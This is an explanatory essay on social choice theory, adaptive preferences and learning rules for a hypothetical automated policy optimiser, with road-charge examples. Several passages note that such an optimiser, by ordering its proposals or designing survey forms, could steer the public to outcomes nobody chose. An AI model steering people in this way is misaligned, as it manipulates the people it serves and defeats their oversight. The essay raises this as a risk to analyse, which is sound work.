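Residents and bus riders prefer the high charge to the low one. Drivers and residents prefer the hourly charge to the high one. Drivers and bus riders prefer the low charge to the hourly one. A system that polls the city every month and switches to whichever charge the majority prefers to the current one will go from low to high to hourly and back to low forever, with two thirds of the city supporting every change. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

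Adding up scores would end the cycle. Suppose drivers give the low, hourly and high charges 10, 5 and 0 points, residents give them 0, 6 and 5, and bus riders give them 3, 0 and 4. The totals are 13, 11 and 9, so the system picks the low charge and stays there. But two thirds of the city would still rather have the high charge than the low one, and the totals are meaningful only if a driver's point is worth as much as a bus rider's, an assumption that majority voting doesn't need.

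Cycles also disappear if people disagree only about how high a single charge should be, and each person likes a charge less the further it is from their favourite. The median favourite then beats every other charge in a majority vote. When there are two or more settings to choose, cycles are usually possible again.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how badly it can fail. His theorem assumes that policies are points in a space of at least two dimensions, that each voter has an ideal point and always votes for whichever policy is closer to it, and that no policy is unbeaten in majority votes. Then, for *any* two policies, a finite chain of majority votes leads from the first to the second. (An unbeaten policy is rare in two dimensions because the voters' ideal points have to balance around it.)

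For example, suppose a policy consists of a daily charge and a monthly bus budget. Drivers want a $2 charge and $1 million for buses, residents want $4 and $1 million, and bus riders want $3 and $3 million. The last three columns show how far each policy is from each group's ideal, counting $1 on the charge as equal to $1 million on buses.

| Policy | Charge | Bus budget (millions) | Drivers | Residents | Bus riders |
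|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3.00 | $1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After vote 1 | $3.00 | $0.40 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.60 |
| After vote 2 | $5.00 | $1.50 | 3.04 | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| After vote 3 | $0.75 | $3.50 | 2.80 | 4.10 | 2.30 |

Each change benefits two of the three groups, but after three votes all three are much further from their ideals than at the start. They would then all vote to go back, which would complete the circle.

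McKelvey's theorem shows that such a chain exists, but voters will follow it only if somebody puts the right proposals forward in the right order. A policy optimiser that both generates the proposals and polls people on them would have the power to do this, whether or not its designers intended it.

### A test that approves a change and its reversal

Economists often judge a policy with a compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky pointed out that the test can approve a change and then approve undoing it.

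Suppose Ann has two bus passes and Ben has one parking permit. A new policy would leave Ann with one bus pass and Ben with two permits. Both would rather have one of each than two of the same.

- Under the new policy, Ben could give Ann a permit. She would have one of each, which she prefers to her original two passes, and Ben would have one permit, as before. The change passes.
- Once the new policy is in force, consider going back. Ann would have two passes again and could give one to Ben. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two permits, and Ann would have one pass, as she does now. The reversal passes too.

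Ann's and Ben's preferences have not changed. The test gives contradictory results because it compares what people have now with the best division of what they would have after the change, which makes each policy look better while it is still hypothetical.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. This rules out two-step circles, but the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that longer ones are still possible. If the winners actually compensate the losers, so that somebody gains at each step and nobody loses, circles are impossible as long as everyone's preferences stay fixed and transitive. However, few real reforms leave nobody worse off.

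### When preferences depend on the present state

Each change in an improvement sequence must be an improvement according to the preferences people hold just before they make it. If one person's preferences are fixed, their improvement sequence cannot return to its start. If preferences change with the state, a sequence can go in a circle with only two states, *x* and *y*, when people living with *x* prefer *y* and people living with *y* prefer *x*.

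Suppose that when a city's congestion charge is $2, residents mainly notice the traffic and want the charge raised to $4, but when it is $4, they mainly notice the cost and want it lowered to $2. A system that measures their wishes perfectly and acts on them will switch between the two charges forever. No reform of the voting system would help, because everybody in the city agrees with every switch.

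In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He argues that such a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes. He proposes that people's preferences are adaptive, meaning that if people living with *x* prefer *y* to *x*, they still prefer *y* to *x* once they have got used to living with *y*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there.

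This definition directly rules out the two-state circle, because people who prefer *y* while living with *x* still prefer *y* once they have it and won't want to go back. An earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005), uses "anti-adaptive" for the opposite pattern, where people value a state less because they are in it.

But adaptive preferences do not rule out longer circles. Suppose everyone in the city has the same tastes, which depend on the charge in force. With a low charge, people rank the options as the bus riders did in the first table. With a high charge they rank them as the residents did, and with an hourly charge as the drivers did. They will then go from the low charge to the high one, then to the hourly one, and back to the low one. Every step fits the definition of adaptive preferences, since people never regret the step they have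 just taken. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with the same structure, a Condorcet cycle in which one population holds the three rankings at different times instead of three groups holding them at once.

### Ruling out longer circles

Von Weizsäcker's first theorem adds three conditions that rule out these longer circles. It concerns a person who consumes varying amounts of several goods and whose tastes depend on what they consumed in the previous period.

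- Continuity means that a very small change in the goods or in the person's tastes doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- Non-satiation means that the person always prefers more of every good.
- Regularity concerns indifference curves, which join combinations that a person likes equally. If two such curves represent different tastes, they may cross at most once. Von Weizsäcker calls this condition "single crossing" in his 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*.

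Under these conditions, adaptive preferences imply that no improvement sequence can return to its start.

For two goods, say car trips and bus trips, the proof shortens a supposed circle one step at a time. No step can leave the person with less of both goods. If a step gives them more of both, they would prefer the later combination whatever their tastes, so they could have skipped the one before it. The remaining steps swap one good for the other. If these all went in the same direction, the person would never get back to the start, so somewhere a swap towards buses must follow a swap towards cars, or the other way round.

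Suppose the person first swaps towards cars. This makes them value car trips more, but they still accept a second swap back towards buses. That swap would have looked even better with their earlier tastes, so they could have moved directly to its result. Any circle would therefore imply a shorter one, and eventually a two-step circle, which can't exist.

With more than two goods, regularity must also include the assumption that detours are unnecessary. If a person can improve from *x* to *y* and then from *y* to *z*, some mixture of *x* and *z* must also work as the middle step. Von Weizsäcker applies this assumption repeatedly to flatten a path through many goods until the two-good proof applies.

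He also offers a simpler argument, which requires comparing satisfaction under different tastes. Suppose people are most satisfied with a given combination of goods when they are used to it. Each step of an improvement sequence then raises satisfaction when the person moves and possibly again as they adapt. Because satisfaction keeps rising, the person can't end up back where they began.

The theorem does not apply to the three-charge circle because the circle involves only three separate options, with nothing in between and no sense in which one offers more of everything. It also does not apply to a policy optimiser that picks from a short menu, which can therefore go in circles even if its public's preferences are perfectly adaptive.

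The theorem also applies only to one person's preferences. Fixed preferences count as adaptive, since a person who never changes their mind never regrets an improvement. The drivers, residents and bus riders in the Condorcet example have fixed preferences, so they satisfy von Weizsäcker's definition, but their majority votes still go in circles.

Real tastes change gradually, and people keep moving from one set of goods to another in the meantime. For this case, von Weizsäcker proves the result for preferences that are "smoothly adaptive", which roughly means that as long as the goods stay the same, getting used to them never makes a person less satisfied, even temporarily.

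### A measure of progress

The second theorem applies when improvement sequences never go in circles and a person with a constant budget facing constant prices always ends up buying the same things, whatever their initial tastes. There is then a function *V* of the goods alone such that *V*(*y*) is higher than *V*(*x*) if and only if an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. So *V* measures progress without depending on the person's current tastes.

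The proof is based on what people buy after their tastes have settled. Von Weizsäcker shows that if a person ends up buying *y* at prices where they could have afforded *x*, then an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. A circle in these long-run choices would therefore imply a circle of improvements, and the theorem assumes there are none. Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker showed that choices without such circles match those of someone maximising a fixed function, which here is *V*.

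A small example shows how *V* relates to actual tastes. Suppose a household is used to *a* car trips and *b* bus trips a week. It judges any other combination, of *c* car trips and *d* bus trips, by the score

*a*/*c* + *b*/*d*,

where a lower score is better. What the household already has always scores 2, so a change is an improvement if it scores below 2. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 have a product below 1. Every improvement therefore makes *c* × *d* larger than *a* × *b*, and *V* is simply car trips times bus trips.

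Suppose two households each prefer their own way of life. The first makes 12 car trips and 4 bus trips a week, and the second makes 7 and 12. The first gives the second's combination a score of 12/7 + 4/12, or about 2.05, the second gives the first's a score of about 3.58, and each rejects the other's combination. In a survey, both households would say they were satisfied, and their answers would not show which was better off.

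But *V* is 48 for the first household and 84 for the second, so an improvement sequence should lead from the first combination to the second, and one does, through the intermediate combination of 9 car trips and 7 bus trips. The first step scores 1.90, and the second scores 1.87 when judged by the household's new tastes. No improvement sequence leads in the other direction, because *V* would have to fall.

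*V* only ranks combinations, so going from 48 to 84 doesn't mean the household is 75% better off. Calling the second combination better at all requires a further assumption, which von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom: people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. Whether this assumption is enough depends on which period's preferences should count.

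The approach also supports some conventional comparisons of national income. Suppose preferences are adaptive and a change raises national income by both the Hicks–Kaldor and Scitovsky tests, judged by people's initial preferences. Von Weizsäcker shows that the change still counts as a rise in income at the prices that emerge afterwards.

### Why the starting point can matter

Adaptive preferences make people reluctant to leave what they have. This keeps step-by-step improvement from going in circles, but it can also keep people from moving to a better state. In the household example, people eventually spend half their budget on each kind of trip, whatever they did before. This would not hold if habit had a stronger effect.

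Suppose the score is *a*³/*c* + *b*³/*d* instead, and the household can afford 16 car trips, 20 bus trips or any mixture at those prices. A household that starts with 12 car trips and 5 bus trips gradually gives up the bus, while one that starts with 8 car trips and 10 bus trips gives up the car. Their preferences are still adaptive and neither household goes in circles, but their starting points determine where they end up.

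*V* is now the square of the car trips plus the square of the bus trips, which is 256 for 16 car trips and 400 for 20 bus trips. The household that drives everywhere is therefore worse off by the theory's own measure. An improvement sequence could take it from almost all car trips to almost all bus trips, but doing so in small steps would put it about 28% over budget at the most expensive point. Von Weizsäcker notes that someone in this situation could borrow to cover the extra spending, but that most people wouldn't know the opportunity existed.

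This household isn't stagnating by the definition used so far, because it can't afford anything it currently likes better, but it is still in a bad place to stop. A policy optimiser that makes only affordable changes that people already want would leave it there, though a procedure with some randomness might keep other options open.

Von Weizsäcker suggests that whole countries get stuck in the same way. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and he conjectures that the three systems differ in *V*, so that two of the countries could improve. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure *V* for any of them. The strong preferences he cites would look the same if all three systems were equally good.

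He then argues that a society which decides everything by majority vote must stagnate, because most voters will favour what they already have. Markets escape this because an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have voted against and then come to like. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. But people can't opt out of a new tax the way they can ignore a new phone, so the argument gives only limited support to a government that imposes a policy and expects people to approve of it later. They might have come to approve of a different replacement for the old policy just as readily.

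### Do people actually behave like this?

People often want a change for its own sake. Someone who has eaten meat for three days may want fish, and after three days of fish may want meat, which is again the smallest circle. Von Weizsäcker's answer is to look at a longer period. Over a month, the person has a steady taste for a mixture of meat and fish, and habits become visible, such as the habit of eating a lot of meat in Argentina.

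Richard Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, written in response to an earlier talk by von Weizsäcker, considers the search for novelty so common that economists should reject the absence of circles "out of hand". He describes a consumer who divides an income *m* between two goods and whose taste for the first depends on how much of it they have just had. Up to half the budget, having more increases the taste for it. Beyond that, having more reduces it. If *z* is the share of income spent on the first good, then

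*z*(next) = *km*² × *z*(1 − *z*),

where *k* measures how strongly experience affects taste. With *km*² = 3.2, the consumer ends up spending about 51% of their income on the good in one period and 80% in the next, and then repeats this forever. Each choice is the best one by the tastes of the moment. A 10% rise in income takes *km*² to about 3.87, in the range where Day finds that spending can follow long cycles or never repeat at all. A variant of the model produces irregular drinking binges, with long periods of near sobriety in between.

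Averaging works well for the regular cycle, since the consumer spends about 66% on the good over any two periods. It is harder for an irregular sequence, where there is no right length of time to average over. Averaging also suits meals better than policies. A city can't treat two alternating tax systems as a pleasant mixture, because people have to live under each one for years and pay for every change.

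The evidence doesn't settle which pattern is more common. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand in which people who bought more of something in the past tend to buy more of it now. Day accepts that experience affects demand but considers the statistical work poorly suited to testing for circles. Habits could be strong on average and still allow circles for some goods or some people.

Von Weizsäcker (2014) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg examines this argument as an indirect proof: if preferences were anti-adaptive, behaviour would be unpredictable, but behaviour is fairly predictable, so preferences must be adaptive. Vanberg objects that there are other possibilities. People might have adaptive preferences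 about where they live and anti-adaptive ones about what they eat, for example, and still be fairly predictable. This seems right, so a policy optimiser would need evidence about whether the particular preferences it relies on are adaptive.

### What the measure would permit

Vanberg also doubts the Improvement Axiom. Someone who learns to enjoy the piano may be glad to have started. Smoking and drinking also create tastes for themselves, but many people would refuse to start if they could see where each small step would lead. Von Weizsäcker treats the smoker as someone stuck in a state with a lower *V*, and suggests that cigarette advertising is illegitimate if it keeps people there. This answers the doubt only if *V* is lower for smokers, and *V* would have risen if each extra cigarette was an improvement by the smoker's tastes at the time.

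Another objection is that *V* could justify coercion. The household with 12 car trips and 4 bus trips rejects a direct move to 7 car trips and 12 bus trips, yet *V* ranks that combination higher. A government might conclude that the household is mistaken and force it to move, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Vanberg argues that if the aim is to respect people's own choices, one doesn't need a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive.

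Von Weizsäcker's theory is meant to support a free society in which people make gradual improvements, with no planner searching for an overall optimum. But *V* itself does not enforce this, so a system told to maximise *V* would jump straight to the highest value it could reach. A system limited to changes people want at the time would have to go through 9 and 7 first, and the household could stop there.

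Even then, what people want at the time may depend on how someone asks them. In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues reported on seriously ill patients who filled in forms about their future care. When comfort care was already ticked, 77% chose it, but when life extension was ticked, only 43% chose comfort care. After the researchers explained this and let everyone choose again, hardly anyone changed their answer. An improvement sequence takes the preference at each step as given, so whoever designs the form could influence where the sequence leads.

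One reply is that outside influence is acceptable as long as many influences compete and none has a monopoly. Critics answer that competition isn't enough, because people also need the time, education and confidence to examine their own preferences. They add that too many options can make people rely on defaults even more. A policy optimiser would raise both concerns if it designed the questions as well as the policies.

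### Adapting to deprivation

The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for something more troubling, which he illustrated with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that his own use is closely related. His definition covers both learning to love Paris and learning to stop wanting what one can't have.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor or mistreated may ask for little and report that they are content. He drew on a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, while hardly any of the widows did. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later described malnourished women in rural India who had not thought of their lack of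 clean water as an injustice until a government programme encouraged them to. Both concluded that a society should judge itself partly by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or get an education.

The theory has a partial answer, because *V* can be higher for an option people would reject than for what they have. Suppose the two goods in the household example are food and schooling, and a family has 12 units of food and 1 of schooling. By the first score, it would reject 6 of food and 7 of schooling. But *V* is 12 for what it has and 42 for what it rejects, so the theory implies that the family could reach a better life through steps it would welcome. Non-satiation also means that more of everything always counts as better, however content people are with less. A system that maximised *reported* satisfaction would have neither safeguard.

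The answer fails if habit is strong enough. Under the second score, which uses cubes, the same family would give up less than a twentieth of a unit of food for a second unit of schooling. *V* no longer corrects for this, since it is now 145 for the family's present life and 85 for the more balanced one. This happens because *V* comes from what people choose after they have adapted, and deprivation has shaped those choices too.

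Judging by health and education directly avoids that problem but creates another, since somebody has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. People also adapt in ways that deserve respect. Someone who loses their hearing may build a life they value, and it would be insulting to treat their contentment as an error. Elster distinguished the fox's unconscious change in preferences from deliberately learning to want what one can have. A policy optimiser that observes only people's choices would have trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases people stop asking for what they can't have.

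## The tradeoff between steadiness and speed of adaptation

Even a policy optimiser that knew which wishes to act on would have to decide how fast to act on them. If it reacts strongly to each new reading, random errors in the data will keep changing its policy, but if it waits for years of evidence, people may want something else by the time it responds.

### Following one moving target

Suppose the best road charge shifts a little every month as the city grows and tastes change, regardless of the current charge. (If the charge also shapes tastes, a small tracking error may only mean that the public has moved towards the policy.) Each shift is a random step up or down with variance *q*. The city's monthly reading of the best charge has a random error with variance *r*. After each reading, the system moves its charge towards that reading by a fraction *a* of the gap, called the gain.

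Let *E* be the average squared gap between the charge and the best charge in the long run. The update closes a fraction *a* of the gap, which leaves (1 − *a*)²*E*. It also lets in *a*²*r* of noise, and then the best charge moves again and adds *q*. In the long run the gap is as large after a month as before it, so

*E* = (1 − *a*)²*E* + *a*²*r* + *q*, which gives *E* = (*a*²*r* + *q*)/(2*a* − *a*²).

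For a small gain *a*, the total error is roughly *ar*/2 + *q*/(2*a*). The first term is the error from noise, which grows with the gain, and the second is the error from lag, which shrinks as the gain grows. Their sum is smallest when *a* is the square root of *q*/*r*.

Suppose the best charge typically moves by 10 cents a month and the readings are typically off by a dollar, so *q* = 0.01 and *r* = 1.

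| Gain | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total squared error | Typical error | Typical monthly change in the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 | 71 cents | 1 cent |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 32 cents | 11 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 | 59 cents | 58 cents |

At a gain of 0.01, readings more than 69 months old still carry half the weight in the government's estimate, according to the half-life formula in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024). Drivers can plan around the charge, but it mostly suits the city as it was some years ago. At a gain of 0.5, the half-life is one month, and the government typically changes the charge by 58 cents when the best charge has moved by only 10. At 0.1, the half-life is between six and seven months, and the errors from noise and lag are equal.

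The exact best gain here is about 0.095. The formulas in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) imply that the gain of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings, settles at the same value. Small mistakes in the gain don't matter much. Roughly halving it to 0.05 raises the squared error to 0.13, and roughly doubling it to 0.2 raises the error to 0.14.

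But no gain eliminates the error. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) finds a similar lower limit on the error, made up of noise and drift, for a wider class of optimisation problems.

Better measurement lowers the minimum typical error. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) uses the fact that averaging independent readings divides the noise variance by their number. With ten independent readings a month, *r* falls to 0.1, the best gain rises to 0.27 and the typical error falls to 19 cents. The charge still changes by only about 10 cents a month, so the city adapts faster without becoming less steady. Averaging reduces only the errors that are independent between sensors, so it doesn't help when a rainstorm skews all ten in the same way.

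### Why a shrinking gain fails

If the best charge never moved, a decreasing gain would be more accurate in the long run than a constant one. With a constant gain of 0.1, noise would keep the squared error at 0.053 forever. A decreasing gain of 1/*t*, as in the inflation model, averages all the readings equally, so the squared error after *t* months is *r*/*t*. It falls to 0.01 after 100 months and keeps falling.

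When the best charge changes over time, the same average reflects its past values. In the example, the average's typical error is 36 cents after one year, 64 cents after ten and $1.42 after fifty. But a system that assumes the best charge is fixed would report a smaller margin of error every year, because it would have more data.

The square-root rule assumes random steps, which partly cancel out. If the best charge instead rises by 10 cents every month, a system with a gain of 0.1 ends up a dollar behind. Khodadadian's bound covers this drift too, because it holds for any sequence of changes with a given total of squared steps. The gain that minimises a simplified version of the bound follows a cube root instead of a square root. For the road charge, it is the cube root of 2*q*/*r*, or 0.27, nearly three times the best gain for random steps.

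The gain should be lower when errors persist from month to month, because several readings that agree may all contain the same error. If the correlation between consecutive months' errors is 0.5, Khodadadian's formula reduces the gain from 0.27 to 0.19.

A city rarely knows how fast its target is moving. Khodadadian handles this by running several trackers side by side, each with its own gain, and giving more weight to those that have been accurate. The combined error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trackers. The method needs a separate, unbiased measurement of the target to score the trackers against. For a road charge, this might be an occasional careful survey, although one that everyone trusts may be hard to get.

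A constant gain can also be useful when nothing is drifting. In the inflation model, it sometimes freed the government from a mistaken belief. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, describe an unchanging problem on which a method that keeps tracking outperforms any method that converges, and they report the same advantage in computer Go.

### Options that nobody is using

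So far, each month's reading has shown where the best charge lies, regardless of the charge in force. But a government often learns only about the policy it is using. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only the payout of the one they play.

Regret is the usual measure of performance. It is the total reward a decision-maker misses compared with a hypothetical oracle that knows every option's average reward. Dynamic regret uses an oracle that takes the best option in every round, whereas a static oracle must keep one option throughout.

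Suppose a flat charge scores 72 in each of six summer months and 50 in each of six winter months, while an hourly charge scores 60 every month. The static oracle keeps the flat charge all year and scores 732 in total. The dynamic oracle uses the flat charge in summer and the hourly charge in winter, and scores 792. A city that always uses the flat charge therefore has zero static regret but a dynamic regret of 60 points a year. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) defines an intermediate benchmark, an oracle that can switch only a limited number of times, which seems a fairer standard for policies that are expensive to change.

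If rewards could change without limit, no method could guarantee good results. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) therefore introduces a variation budget *V*. The largest change in any option's average reward from one round to the next, summed over all *T* rounds, may not exceed *V*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the changes may be gradual or sudden.

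With *K* options, Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst-case dynamic regret of any method is at least a constant times

(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

They also give a method that matches this bound, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of *K*.

The lower bound comes from an example in which every option scores 0.5 on average except one, which scores 0.5 + *ε*, and a random draw picks a new best option after every block of *n* rounds. It takes about 1/*ε*² rounds to tell such a small advantage from noise. If *ε* is about 1/√*n*, the block ends just as it is becoming clear which option is best. The city then loses about √*n* per block, or *T*/√*n* over all *T*/*n* blocks. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss, but each new draw uses up *ε* of the variation budget. The shortest blocks that the budget allows have *n* = (*T*/*V*)^(2/3), which makes the total loss *V*^(1/3)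 × *T*^(2/3).

If *V* stays fixed while *T* grows eightfold, the regret bound grows only fourfold, so the bound on average loss per round halves. If *V* grows in proportion to *T*, so does regret, and the average loss never disappears. A government in a society that keeps changing at the same pace can't expect to eliminate this loss by learning for longer. These are worst cases, though, and the city with summer and winter scores could do better by using a calendar.

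Rexp3, the method Besbes and colleagues propose, picks options at random, favouring those that have produced high rewards but always leaving each one some chance. After each block of rounds, it discards everything it has learned. In their simulations with two options and a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as *T*^0.70, close to the predicted power of two thirds. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, a sliding window of recent data and gradual discounting can all achieve the best possible order of regret, so the speed of forgetting seems to matter more than the technique.

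Forgetting alone doesn't produce data on options that nobody uses. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, points out that an inferior option can become the best one without any change in the reward of the option in use. Suppose the city tried an hourly charge ten years ago and dropped it because drivers couldn't find out the price before they set off. Now they can look it up on their phones. The flat charge scores the same as it always has, so even perfect measurements of it wouldn't show that the hourly charge is now better. To find out, the city has to try the hourly charge again or learn from a city that has.

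Suppose the hourly charge is still 5 points worse, and each month the city tries it with a probability of 1 in 20. The city loses a quarter of a point a month on average from these trials. If the hourly charge then becomes 5 points better, the city takes about 20 months to find out and misses about 100 points. With a probability of 1 in 5, it would miss only about 25 points, but it would lose a full point a month on average for as long as the hourly charge was worse. Zhang proves that, in a class of problems where one option may improve unseen, a method that loses less while nothing changes must risk losing more when something does.

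Some abandoned policies don't need another trial. Zhang shows that if no option's score can move by more than *B* over the whole period, and the scores are free of noise, the decision-maker can try everything once and permanently drop anything more than 2*B* behind the leader. If *B* is 10 points, a policy that starts 30 points behind can never catch up. But this is safe only with a reliable limit on future change, and few governments would have one for the next forty years.

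### An urn that keeps every option open

Bandit methods need a score for each policy, and voters may not agree on one. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, propose a procedure that asks people only to choose between two options at a time. It starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with one option. Most rounds go as follows:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls.
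2. The voter picks the option they prefer, which becomes the collective decision for that round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and returns both balls to the urn. (If the two labels match, nothing changes.)

With a small probability, called the mutation rate, someone instead draws a single ball and relabels it with a randomly chosen option.

Without mutation, an option that loses its last ball can never come back, so chance eventually removes every option but one. This happens even when the voters have no majority favourite, so the survivor may just have been lucky. A mutation rate that is too small for the number of balls has nearly the same effect. The urn then contains a single option most of the time and occasionally switches to another.

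With a small mutation rate and enough balls, the urn spends most of its time close to a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no option has a positive average majority margin against a random draw from the lottery. An option that beats every other in majority votes gets a probability of 1.

When majorities go in circles, the lottery divides the chances among several options. Suppose the drivers, residents and bus riders whose votes led from the low charge to the high one, then to the hourly one and back, now make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the city. The high charge then beats the low one by 20 percentage points, the hourly charge beats the high one by 50, and the low charge beats the hourly one by 30. The maximal lottery gives the low charge a 50% chance, the high charge 30% and the hourly charge 20%.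 Against this lottery, the low charge loses by 20 points the 30% of the time that the high charge is drawn and wins by 30 points the 20% of the time that the hourly charge is drawn, so its average margin is zero. The other two charges also average zero, so no majority has a reason to insist on any one charge.

The procedure also adapts when voters change their minds. Suppose the bus riders adopt the residents' ranking. The hourly charge now beats both alternatives, and its balls gradually fill most of the urn. Nobody has to announce that preferences have changed or hold a new election, because each round depends only on the current balls and the current voters. But the procedure can select only labels that someone has included.

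Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that mutation leads to some poor decisions, because it keeps reintroducing options that voters dislike. A few decisions may even be worse for everyone than another available option. Suppose 90% of the balls in the urn carry the majority's favourite, and two thirds of voters prefer it to each alternative. The process still selects something else in 7% of rounds. If each round set the policy for a month, the city would have, on average, nearly one month a year under a policy that two thirds of voters like less than the favourite.

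Convergence can also be slow. In a simulation with 900 voters, 50 balls and a clear majority favourite, it took 177 rounds before the favourite held at least 90% of the balls almost all the time. At one round a month, that is nearly 15 years. The simulation of a three-option circle used 5,000 balls and ran for 500,000 rounds.

These delays matter less if most rounds are only survey questions. Brandl and Brandt note that the process can run comparisons more often than it draws actual decisions. A city could put thousands of comparisons to residents online and draw a policy once a year. The draw would still be random, so with the 50–30–20 lottery, the policy would change in 62% of draws.

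### What change itself costs

People plan around rules, so an unsteady charge weakens the response it was meant to encourage. Suppose a yearly train pass costs $600 and a commuter drives into the centre 240 days a year. At a daily charge of $3, driving costs $720 a year in charges alone, so the pass looks worth buying. If the charge might fall to $2 next month, the commuter could end up paying only $480 and may put off buying the pass. Firms deciding where to put a warehouse and families choosing where to live have the same problem on a larger scale. Each revision also makes work for officials, who have to publish the new charge, and for drivers, who have to notice it.

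The formula for tracking error includes none of these drawbacks. One way to account for them is to keep updating the estimate every month but change the charge less often. With a gain of 0.1, changing the charge only once a year raises the average squared error from about 0.11 to 0.16, but drivers then get one change of about 36 cents a year instead of twelve of about 11 cents. The error is still much lower than with monthly revision at a gain of 0.5. Similarly, with the language-model planners, a few long tax years produced much higher welfare than many short ones.

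Switching costs also change the effect of drift. If switching policies loses 10 points up front and then gains 1 point a month, it is worthwhile only if the new policy stays better for more than ten months. Faster drift requires faster learning, but it can also mean that a government is right not to act on some of what it learns. Keeping the old policy in such a case isn't stagnation, because the new one is no better after subtracting the loss from switching.

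Research on voting has found that a tiny change in preferences can require a large change in the outcome. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (Zech, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies elections in which a rule selects a committee based on which candidates voters approve of. When preferences change, the aim is to find a committee that wins under the new preferences and keeps as many old members as possible.

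Their results apply equally well to a city that can afford two of four projects. Suppose its four districts approve of the following:

| District | Approved projects |
|---|---|
| North | Bus lane, tram |
| East | Bus lane, car park |
| South | Cycle path, tram |
| West | Cycle path, car park |

The city builds the bus lane and the cycle path, which gives every district exactly one project it approves of. Then North stops approving of the bus lane. Now only the tram and the car park together would give every district a project it approves of, so the city would have to replace both projects because one district changed its mind about one.

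This happens under any Thiele rule, the family of rules that Zech and colleagues study, if a voter's second approved member counts for less than the first. Such rules spread representation more widely than plain approval voting, which just counts approvals, but they are less steady. Here, plain approval voting would leave the cycle path, the tram and the car park tied on two approvals each, so the city could keep the cycle path and replace only the bus lane. If the city replaced it with the tram, East would get nothing.

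Zech and colleagues prove that finding the winning committee closest to the old one is easy under approval voting. The computer includes everyone above the cutoff and fills the remaining places from tied candidates, old members first. Under every other Thiele rule the problem is coNP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. A computer can check all six pairs in the project example immediately, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 projects from 100. In experiments by Zech and colleagues, settling ties by a fixed order of candidates replaced far more members than necessary. Settling them in favour of the current committee replaces fewer, and the result is still a winner under the new preferences.

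A city could instead limit how much may change at once. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) surveys models that cap the share of a committee that voters can replace in one election. In the project example, a limit of one replacement would leave one or more districts with nothing they want, at least for a while. Staggered terms have a similar effect. Elkind and colleagues describe a scientific association that elects a third of its council each year, so replacing the whole council takes three years even if voters' opinions change completely. This protects the association from brief swings in opinion, but it delays the response to a lasting change just as much.

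### Trying policies on people

When a city tries a policy that turns out badly, the people living under it bear the loss, and other people may get most of the benefit of what was learned years later. A gambler trying out slot machines bears the losses and also gets the information. Regret adds up losses without tracking who bears them, so a method can have low regret while repeatedly imposing its failed trials on the same poor district.

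Consent is also harder to obtain than in a medical trial, because nobody can opt out of a road charge and still use the road. A public vote is a partial substitute, but a majority can vote to experiment on a minority. The city can help by publishing the plan and an end date in advance, compensating people who lose, and choosing among suitable districts by lottery instead of picking the one least able to object. The size of the possible harm matters more than any of these safeguards. A month of bad tolls is easy to put right, but a child can't get back a year spent in a failed school experiment. A system that explores by picking options at random should therefore never be able to pick a trial that risks such irreversible harm without separate approval.

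On the other hand, keeping a policy without testing alternatives can also do harm. In the inflation model, the public was worse off every year because the government saw no reason to run an experiment. People tend to judge a failed trial more harshly than an old policy that does the same damage, so officials who have to answer for the trials they approve are likely to experiment too little.

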